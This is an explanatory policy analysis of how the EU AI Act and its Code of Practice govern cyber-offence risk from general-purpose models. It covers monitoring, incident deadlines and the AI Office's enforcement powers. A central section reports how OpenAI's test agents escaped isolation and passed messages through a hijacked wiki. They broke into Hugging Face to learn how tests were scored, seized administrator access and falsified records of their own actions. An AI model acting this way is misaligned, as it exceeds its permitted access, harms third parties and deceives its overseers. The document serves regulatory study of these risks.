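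The Act does not exempt open-source models with systemic risk from the duties to assess and mitigate that risk. But according to the European Commission, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals is likely to take far less, so nobody downstream is likely to have the same duties. The original provider therefore has to consider such modifications before publishing the model.

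Enforcement is harder too. CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, but the weights remained freely downloadable. CEPS proposes placing obligations on platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. This would make dangerous models harder to find for people with little skill, but determined attackers could still get them from mirrors and file-sharing networks.

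Open models have an advantage for defenders, who can run them on their own computers without a foreign company's permission. No government can switch them all off overnight. The Commission's plan accordingly encourages organisations to use open-source models for defence, although it also expects criminals to gain frontier abilities as those models improve. These two positions are consistent as long as the full abilities of the models used for defence pose an acceptable risk.

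The Code's examples of staged access include not offering the parameters for download at first, which suggests a compromise. A provider could run the model as an online service while defenders repair the flaws it finds, then publish the parameters if a new assessment shows that the risk without any safeguards has become acceptable. The publication date would have to depend on how many organisations have installed the repairs, not on how many flaws the model has found.

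## Updating the judgement after release and after incidents

A provider uses what it knows at the time of release to decide whether a model is acceptable. Afterwards, attackers find new uses for the model, outsiders find ways around its safeguards, and the provider may add tools or train it further. The Code therefore requires signatories to keep monitoring the model, update its Model Report when the case for accepting the risk weakens, and report serious incidents.

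### Monitoring and new Model Reports

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires "appropriate" monitoring of a model from the day it goes on the market until its provider retires it. The monitoring must help the provider judge whether the risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The Code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs, and searches of known malware and public forums. If anyone can download the model, the provider has to rely mostly on the methods that don't need its own logs.

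Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. A provider normally can't hold back an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Examples are the occurrence of a condition that the signatory named in the report, a material change in the model's abilities or use, a better test that casts doubt on the old results, and a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update and the underlying assessment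 before offering the new version. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define.

Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. A company that releases models quickly may rarely have to make this update, because newer models may overtake a model before six months have passed, so that it is no longer among the company's most capable. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. For cyber offence, updates triggered by events therefore matter more than the fixed schedule.

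### What monitoring can show about misuse

Tests before release can't show how many criminals will use a model, how often they will attack, or which parts of an attack they will use it for. Until people use the model, a provider can only guess two of the four factors in the invented hospital example: the number of groups and the attempts per group.

The provider won't catch every group, but it can estimate how many it has missed. Suppose its monitoring identifies 60 criminal groups that use the model against hospitals. Police and security firms independently identify 50, of which 25 are also on the provider's list. Since the provider found half of the groups on the other list, it has probably found about half of all groups. That suggests a total of about 120, of which the provider has missed about 60.

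In the hospital example, expected harm reaches the provider's limit at 100 groups, even if the model makes none of them more successful. The 85 known groups are below that number, but the estimated total of 120 is above it and would require a new assessment. The true total may be even higher, because the estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, and careless groups are more likely to appear on both.

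Providers' published cases contain similar information. In the extortion case Anthropic reported in 2025, one criminal attacked 17 organisations in a month, a rate of about 200 a year. The hospital example assumes two attempts a year for each group. The criminal attacked many kinds of organisation, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a provider that had assumed two attempts would have good reason to revise its estimate.

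Anthropic's 2025 report on the state-sponsored espionage campaign also included failed attacks. The attackers tried about 30 targets and got into only a few. A provider may see such failures in its logs and can use them to estimate a success rate. The total number of disrupted networks is less useful because it can include other kinds of misuse. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but this figure combines hacking with scams and covert propaganda.

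At the fourth meeting of the signatories' taskforce on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways that analysing real-world use can support monitoring and complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Anthropic's individual cases and OpenAI's total can't currently be combined. A common way of counting would help, such as separate totals for hacking groups, attempts and successful intrusions.

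The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a provider may change its safety approach because competitors are releasing potentially unsafe models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office wants providers to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This restriction is sensible because, without it, evidence that the market has become more dangerous could lead every provider to relax its own rules.

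Monitoring can miss misuse because an attacker can divide an operation between several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole, or use a downloaded model for the most suspicious steps. A low count of detected misuse is therefore weak evidence of low risk unless the provider also estimates how much it misses.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code gives signatories fixed deadlines, which start when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

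| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and the theft or escape of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

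The model's involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion of it is enough to require a report. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. Measure 9.2 also requires an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, but these can come later. While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep its records for at least five years.

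The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. A near miss may require a new Model Report, and data on near misses belong in the report on any related serious incident. Providers can therefore lawfully keep many useful warnings to themselves until a serious incident occurs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

By the day of the taskforce meeting, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't yet know. The company had been testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and the other was a research model it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

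*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, gives the most detailed outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, although they recognised that this was outside their task. Some also falsified records of their own actions. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale.

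The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their inquiry focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response. It is good evidence of how the agents behaved but can't show whether the company should have stopped them sooner. For that, the main source is OpenAI's own technical report, which gives this sequence:

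- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** An alert led staff to agents that were misusing an internal software service. The staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It took the service offline, added protections and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
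- **8 to 13 July:** Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- **19 to 21 July:** A separate alert led OpenAI to discover its agents' role. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

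### Cyber offence or loss of control?

No user asked for the attack on Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that experts thought the incident illustrated both the loss of control over advanced AI and the use of models for cyber-attacks.

The agents escaped their isolation, worked together without permission and falsified records, which supports classifying the incident as loss of control. The Code lists evading human oversight and "colluding" with other models among the sources of systemic risk. But OpenAI could still shut the agents down, which counts against loss of control as the Code defines it. It stopped the tests shortly after it began investigating the July alert, and it could have stopped them in June but chose not to.

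The attack was sophisticated enough to count as cyber offence. The agents used previously unknown flaws and went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. Whether the attack was large-scale is less clear, because most of the damage was to one company. The definition also leaves unclear whether attacks that nobody ordered count.

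The incident belongs in both assessments. The cyber assessment should explain how the agents were able to break in, and the loss-of-control assessment should explain why they tried and why nobody stopped them. The reporting deadline is the same whether the incident is classed as cyber or loss of control, because Measure 9.3 sets the deadline according to what happened to the victim.

### Models that stay inside the company

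The research model was responsible for most of the activity, so it matters whether the Code covers a model that its developer never releases. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese technology site, sets out the argument that the Code doesn't cover such a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The duties also depend on placing a model on the market, and OpenAI never supplied the research model to anyone outside the company.

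The Act's exemption for research and testing before release doesn't cover real-world testing, according to MLex (2026), and it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI hadn't planned a real-world test, but the exemption is based on laboratory work staying in the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for agents running commands on another company's servers.

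The Code's wording supports wider coverage, because the Code also applies to development before release and to the signatory's own use of a model. However, where the Act defines a term, the Act's definition prevails, so the Code can't cover a model that the Act excludes.

As Andrš argues, in-house models can still fall under the Act, but the Commission's guidance on internal use fits a model that writes the code for a company's products better than one that a few researchers use for experiments. The research model was therefore probably not covered in its own right under the current text, at least until it escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies and that the AI Office has sent both companies requests for information.

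This gap matters less for assessing the models that OpenAI sells. Under Measure 7.6, an incident involving a "similar model" can be a reason to update a Model Report, and the Code's definition doesn't require the similar model to be on the market. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider could argue that the exclusion for prototypes applies here too, but it would then be ignoring some of the best evidence about how its product might behave.

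Another internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July. It came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The Code treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of one model. OpenAI's Model Report for Astra should therefore explain why the released version doesn't behave the same way.

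### Why this incident was reportable and the next may not be

Herbosch argues in Lawfare that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code's text supports both claims.

Measure 9.3 expressly covers cyber-attacks, and it applies even if a model's involvement was indirect. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that took part in METR's investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market. One of the model's agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data. This involvement is enough for the measure to apply, because the Code doesn't require the released model to have played the main part.

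OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so the five-day deadline fell on 25 July. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies informed them of their incidents before going public. OpenAI therefore met the deadline if its briefing contained the information that the Code requires. If it sent its initial report on 25 July, its first update was due by 22 August.

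The Act defines serious incidents more narrowly than the Code. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious only if it results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches aren't on the list. Since the Act's definitions prevail, a signatory could argue that the five-day deadline applies only if a breach also causes one of those results. Hugging Face lost private data and control of part of its production system, which is arguably serious harm to property, but a break-in that the victim noticed and repaired within an hour might not qualify.

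Small changes to the facts would weaken the case for reporting. If the research model alone had attacked, the case would depend on whether the Act covers internal models. If the agents had merely misused a website, it would be hard to find a deadline that applied. OpenAI's agents did misuse a dormant German wiki, writing about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has shown measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applies. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but the Commission wouldn't say when.

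Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Providers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Outside researchers discovered the activity on the wiki, and Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Measure 9.1 reduces this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and other outside sources.

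American state laws would have required even less. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, up to mass injury or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation, which took until late August, found that some had.

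If a reporting duty depends on such facts, a company must finish much of its investigation before it knows whether it has to report. The Code's standard of reasonable suspicion is better in this respect. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures before harm occurs. Such a rule could have alerted a regulator to the agents' activity in May or June. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

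### What should change in a cyber assessment

Other providers should also learn from the incident, since the Code counts incidents involving similar models from other companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. It then disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cyber tests. Searching old logs is a sensible first response to another company's incident, because the same behaviour may have gone unnoticed.

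The next step is to add scenarios. One should describe agents that attack an outside organisation because it holds something useful for their task, with no malicious user involved. Another should describe criminals who deliberately run hundreds of cooperating agents, which OpenAI itself now considers a possible threat. An invented example shows why cooperation matters. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of completing any one of them:

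| Invented case | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in 10 billion |
| 700 agents that don't communicate | about 1 in 14 million |
| 700 agents that share every success | more than 99% |

The calculation assumes that each agent succeeds or fails independently and that all 700 attempt every step. Agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller, but testing one agent at a time could still miss most of the danger.

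GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range when it worked alone, but at Hugging Face one of its agents read protected data with a credential it had taken from the shared message board. A provider should therefore specify in each risk tier how many agents work on the attack and whether they can communicate, and should test its model in that setting. It should also test groups that mix weaker and stronger models, because a weaker model can use what a stronger one finds.

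The safety margin has to allow for failures of the test environment and the people monitoring it. The agents gained administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, while OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A provider that relies on its staff to intervene should measure their response time in drills and use it in its risk estimate.

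The margin should also cover falsified test records. If 7% of transcripts contain false entries, a random sample of five has about a 30% chance of including at least one. The 7% figure comes from agents that had joined the message board, so it is probably too high for ordinary tests, but the risk is still a reason to compare transcripts with logs that the agents can't change.

A provider should set separate conditions for accepting public release and internal testing. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol could remain acceptable even though the internal tests were not. The Model Report should include evidence for this, such as how soon those guardrails raise an alert when the provider runs them on the records of the attack.

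A provider could commit to stopping internal tests whenever an agent reaches the internet from a closed environment or gains administrator rights outside its own test machine. OpenAI's staff had evidence of the first in late May and of the second on 5 July. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have resumed cyber tests on 7 July without first showing that the agents could no longer get out.

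## How the EU AI Office checks a provider's claims

A provider writes its own Framework, runs most of its own tests and decides whether its model's risk is acceptable, so the AI Office has to judge how far to trust the provider's claims. Signatories send the Office their Frameworks and Model Reports almost unredacted, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to investigate providers, give them orders and fine them.

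### From a document to an order

The Act doesn't create a licence for models. A signatory normally delivers its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to wait until the AI Office has read it. The Office will therefore often be checking a model that people already use. If the documents leave questions open, the Commission, acting through the Office, has four powers:

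| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and further information | The request must give its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code | The information received isn't enough to judge compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For safeguards, a test under Article 92 must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
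| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 93, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can order better cyber safeguards, even if the provider's Model Report is poorly argued. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws a model, but a company that lost its European market over an untested suspicion would very probably go to court. The Office's strongest powers are therefore hard to use without good tests.

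Before the Commission orders anything, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider can offer commitments at this stage, which the Commission can then make binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This will probably be the usual outcome for cyber offence, since a provider can repair a filter in days while a contested order could take months. The drawback is that the provider knows much better than the Office which commitments would require little effort from it.

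Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could pay up to EUR 600 million. If it saw a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, its expected cost would be EUR 60 million, or about one day's sales. A large provider has more reason to fear losing the European market than to fear the fine.

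Stan reports that a provider can also be fined for refusing an information request or giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, even if it has broken no safety rule. A provider making an inability argument therefore risks a fine if it leaves its model's best runs out of a reply, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### Providers that haven't signed

Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Mätzler, who represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects them to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

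In its gap analysis for cyber offence, a company might explain that it has no risk tiers but caps the expected annual harm to hospitals at EUR 500 million and recalculates that harm for every model. This could be as good as using tiers, since it measures harm directly. But tiers also fix in advance which safeguards a more capable model will need, so the company would have to show how its own system does this. A general assurance that it tests its models thoroughly would not be enough.

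A non-signatory hasn't promised to send the Office a Framework or a Model Report. It must keep technical documentation, including an account of its evaluations and adversarial tests, but only has to hand it over when the Office asks, which may be months after release. It also gives up a possible advantage if it is fined, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting the amount.

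The powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters. According to inside-it.ch's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests. A developer that only publishes parameters for download has much less to lose by not answering than one that sells cloud services in Europe.

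### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives that date, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* of 26 August quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The 29 August date in some reports is therefore too late.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A smaller group received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen described this group as some of the developers of the most advanced models, but wouldn't name them. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen similarly reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet talking to the Office informally. That makes it doubtful whether OpenAI and Anthropic were in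 the first round. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) gives October as the date of the requests to these two companies.

| Round | Known recipients | What the Commission asked about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft of the model, access for external evaluators, use of outsiders' safety advice, monitoring after release |
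| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Security, external evaluation, monitoring of use |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes to risk assessment and security, models that are harder to monitor |

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) dates the second round to 14 October. Virkkunen spoke about the requests in Dublin that day, but she had already named both companies as recipients by 12 October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report from the news site Rapporteur about the November questions.

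Every request must set a deadline, but the Commission hasn't published any of these deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic had both answered the October questions by 4 December, within about two months. Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies are legally required to answer, but according to Euractiv the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying. A company that releases a new model every few months could replace the model in question during such a delay.

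The topics the Commission has published concern how providers protect, share and monitor their models. None directly covers a model's results in cyber tests or how the provider estimated the harm. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, which may have covered these points. The Office should already have signatories' test results, but its main way to get other providers' results is to request them.

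The November questions are more useful for cyber offence. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that the companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment, not just those that caused serious harm. The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses, so a request under Article 91 may be the Office's only way to learn about them in time.

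### Statements and the state of the case

The Commission's tone hardened over the summer. On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). On 11 September, after further news about OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

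In October Virkkunen said that risks currently lie mainly in cybersecurity. She suggested that companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing, but that a company which calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. That rule is too simple for cyber offence, because the Code lets a provider release a highly capable model if its safeguards are good enough. If the Office treated a frank rating such as OpenAI's "Critical" as evidence of wrongdoing, providers would have reason to choose lower ratings, and the Office would lose some of its best information.

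OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily before the October requests, but the Office found them insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, therefore, neither company was subject to formal proceedings under the Act or had been fined.

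Any case will have to address the disputed exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Faisal writes that Commission officials consider the exclusion void once an agent causes harm outside the laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggest a related reading, in which the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both readings are plausible, but no court has confirmed either.

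The Commission could more easily examine the models that the companies had already released, because it wouldn't have to decide whether the Act covers a research model meant only for internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Faisal reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that broke into other organisations during Anthropic's tests. The Commission could ask whether the risk assessments for these models considered attacks that nobody ordered, and whether the companies revised the assessments afterwards.

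This route would also make timing less of a problem. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August. OpenAI could object to a fine for conduct before that date, even though its duties under Article 55 already applied. That objection would be weaker if the fine were for a risk assessment that was still out of date in the autumn.

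The Commission calls these events "loss-of-control incidents", but its inquiry should cover the companies' cyber assessments too.

### Staff and contractors

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). For a rough estimate of how many models it can test, suppose it divides its staff equally among the Code's four named risks, so that nine people work on cyber offence. If testing one model takes four of them 20 business days, each test uses 80 person-days. Nine people who each work 220 days a year have 1,980 person-days, enough to test about 25 models a year if they do nothing else.

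The Office's staff must also read the Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, so they could test the most worrying models properly but not every new version from every provider. It would be sensible to start with models whose providers rely on a narrow inability argument or on untested safeguards.

Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. A run on the UK's hardest cyber range typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and at that price 60 runs on each of six networks would cost about $60,000. Building six realistic networks and bringing out a model's full ability takes people who understand both intrusion and AI agents, and they are much scarcer than computing power. They also need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Act's wording on access is broad enough to cover that version, but the Office should ask for it expressly.

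To get more of these skills, the AI Office has hired a consortium for cyber offence. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, names its members as Capgemini, the consulting firm Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. Capgemini will:

- model emerging cyber offence risks
- develop evaluation tools
- design technical methods for checking compliance
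- carry out technical assessments when the Office asks for them

The last task could matter most in a dispute, because a Model Report may need checking within weeks. The partners' skills are fairly complementary, since large consultancies know what company networks look like, which helps with building realistic cyber ranges, and a measurement laboratory should be good at repeatable tests and accurate error margins. They still may not be able to elicit as much capability from a frontier model as its own developers or a skilled criminal group can. The Office should check this by giving the consortium a model whose abilities are already known and seeing whether the consortium finds them.

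The Act does not currently require technical audits before deployment, and a consortium that works on demand can't create that requirement, although Woollacott's article suggests that the programme could lead to one.

Independence is harder to ensure for consultants than for civil servants, because a firm that helps clients adopt AI may have or want partnerships with the companies whose models it tests. If the Commission appoints outside experts for an evaluation under Article 92, the Act requires them to be independent of any AI provider. The Commission is also developing ways to score the independence of evaluators that providers hire. It would be odd for the Office to apply looser standards to its own contractors, so it should at least have them disclose their business with providers and keep anyone who works on a provider's account away from tests of that provider's models.

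The Office isn't entirely neutral either. It promotes AI innovation as well as supervising providers, and the Commission has been seeking access to the same providers' models for Europe's cyber defence. A provider under investigation could become less willing to grant that access. This is a good reason for the Office to publish its grounds for closing a case as well as for opening one.

### Can the Office keep up with the companies?

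Sceptics can argue that a few dozen officials will never understand a frontier model as well as the company that built it. The company has the training records, years of experience with related models and far more computing power. It also knows which tests it ran and didn't report. Even with these advantages, OpenAI did not quickly notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An official who reads a summary months later is in a much weaker position to assess what happened.

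The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

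The main reply is that checking an argument takes less work than making it, because the Office doesn't have to build a model or repeat every test. To reject an inability argument, it only needs to find one flaw in the premises, such as a scenario that the provider left out or a tool that crashed during the test. It can look for these flaws in the underlying records, which it can demand even if the provider would rather not share them.

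The Office is more likely to find a problem if it requests more transcripts. Suppose a broken tool spoiled 5% of a provider's test runs. Five random transcripts would have only a 23% chance of including at least one of those runs, while 60 would have about a 95% chance. Nobody can read 60 transcripts of up to 100 million tokens each, so the Office would need AI tools to search them, and METR's investigators found such tools often unreliable. The threat of a fine also deters misleading answers only if somebody can recognise them.

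The Office can draw on outside scientists through the Scientific Panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity. They can alert the Office to systemic risks, which gives it grounds to evaluate a model. They have already contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, and in November they discussed the scope of their first work on cyber risk. They can improve a test plan or spot an implausible claim, but they advise part-time and so can't replace a team that runs tests every week.

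Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. The whistleblower channel may be more useful than its low cost suggests, because the Office cannot request information about an event it doesn't know about. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from late May onwards, weeks before anyone outside the company knew that something was wrong.

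The sceptics are probably right that the Office won't discover a new cyber ability before the provider does, or judge subtle questions of elicitation better than the provider's best researchers. It has a fair chance of catching weaker work, such as ten failed runs presented as proof that a model lacks an ability, a missing scenario, or a safeguard that nobody seriously tried to break. The hardest case is a competent provider that leaves out one inconvenient result, because the Office then has to rely on its own tests. The consortium for cyber offence became public only in November.

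## What evidence a regulator can reasonably expect

The AI Office can demand nearly any record a provider holds, but it has the staff to study only some of them closely. Providers could always run another test, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical threshold, but the Code's recitals contain principles from which an official can work out a standard.

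### The principles in the recitals

Four principles in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* bear on the question:

- Proportionality: scrutiny and the level of detail in reports should match the risk at each point in a model's life. A provider need not repeat an assessment that still fits.
- State of the art: providers will often have to use at least the most advanced methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.
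- Precaution: this is particularly important where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment.
- Purpose: readers should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so that the Code stays effective as models change.

Proportionality also has some force outside the recitals. Many of the Code's measures require "appropriate" action, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Suitability and necessity are two parts of the proportionality test that EU law applies to public authorities. The third part, balance, requires that a measure's burden not clearly outweigh its benefit.

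Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this test to AI evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They consider an evaluation suitable if it is realistic, rigorous, specific to the risk and sensitive enough to detect real differences in performance. An evaluation that every model passes, or that every model fails, is not very sensitive. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one would be at least as informative. Balance depends on the model's likely risk, the provider's size and how far the provider caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that has chosen to launch in three weeks can't fairly call a four-week evaluation excessive because it would delay the launch.

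Nine AI Office staff members co-wrote the paper in a personal capacity, and the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) includes a disclaimer that the paper doesn't commit the Office. A provider that follows the paper has a good argument, but no guarantee that the Office will accept it.

### How the principles conflict over cyber risk

The most informative cyber tests are new, realistic ranges, but building them takes scarce specialists, so requiring one for every model would be disproportionate. Requiring a frontier developer to do more runs on a range it already has is usually proportionate, because runs are cheap. Proportionality is a stronger objection to requiring it to recruit a thousand test participants.

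State-of-the-art methods can also be too weak for the decision at hand. Models solved several of the AI Security Institute's ranges within months, so a provider testing its next model in December might have learned little from the best range available in April. If the best method leaves real doubt, the provider has to widen its safety margin to account for it or treat the model as having reached the tier.

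Precaution conflicts most directly with proportionality. Catastrophic AI-enabled cyber-attacks haven't happened, so the data on them will stay poor, and an official could use that to justify endless demands for evidence. But the recital on precaution has only one concrete consequence, which is that signatories should take trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks. Mougan and colleagues reconcile the two principles by having evaluators start with cheap tests and move to harder ones until they are confident enough in their estimate. Reaching that confidence then counts for a lot when weighed against the burden of testing.

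Their worked example concerns attackers who use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three sets of tests:

| Test | What the model faces | Best use | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Code segments with planted flaws, pointed out to the model | Screening, since failure is informative and success is only a weak sign of risk | Low |
| BountyBench | Conditions close to those of working security experts, with tasks from several stages of an attack | Showing how far a model gets and how it fails | Higher, because testers must set up several systems |
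| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws | More precise results | Apparently the highest |

An official could require the screening test first and ask for the other two only if there are signs of higher risk. This sequence suits a small or older model. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which has already taken over a hardened test network, the screening test would be a waste of time. None of the three tests covers intrusion into a company network, so a provider would need other tests for that.

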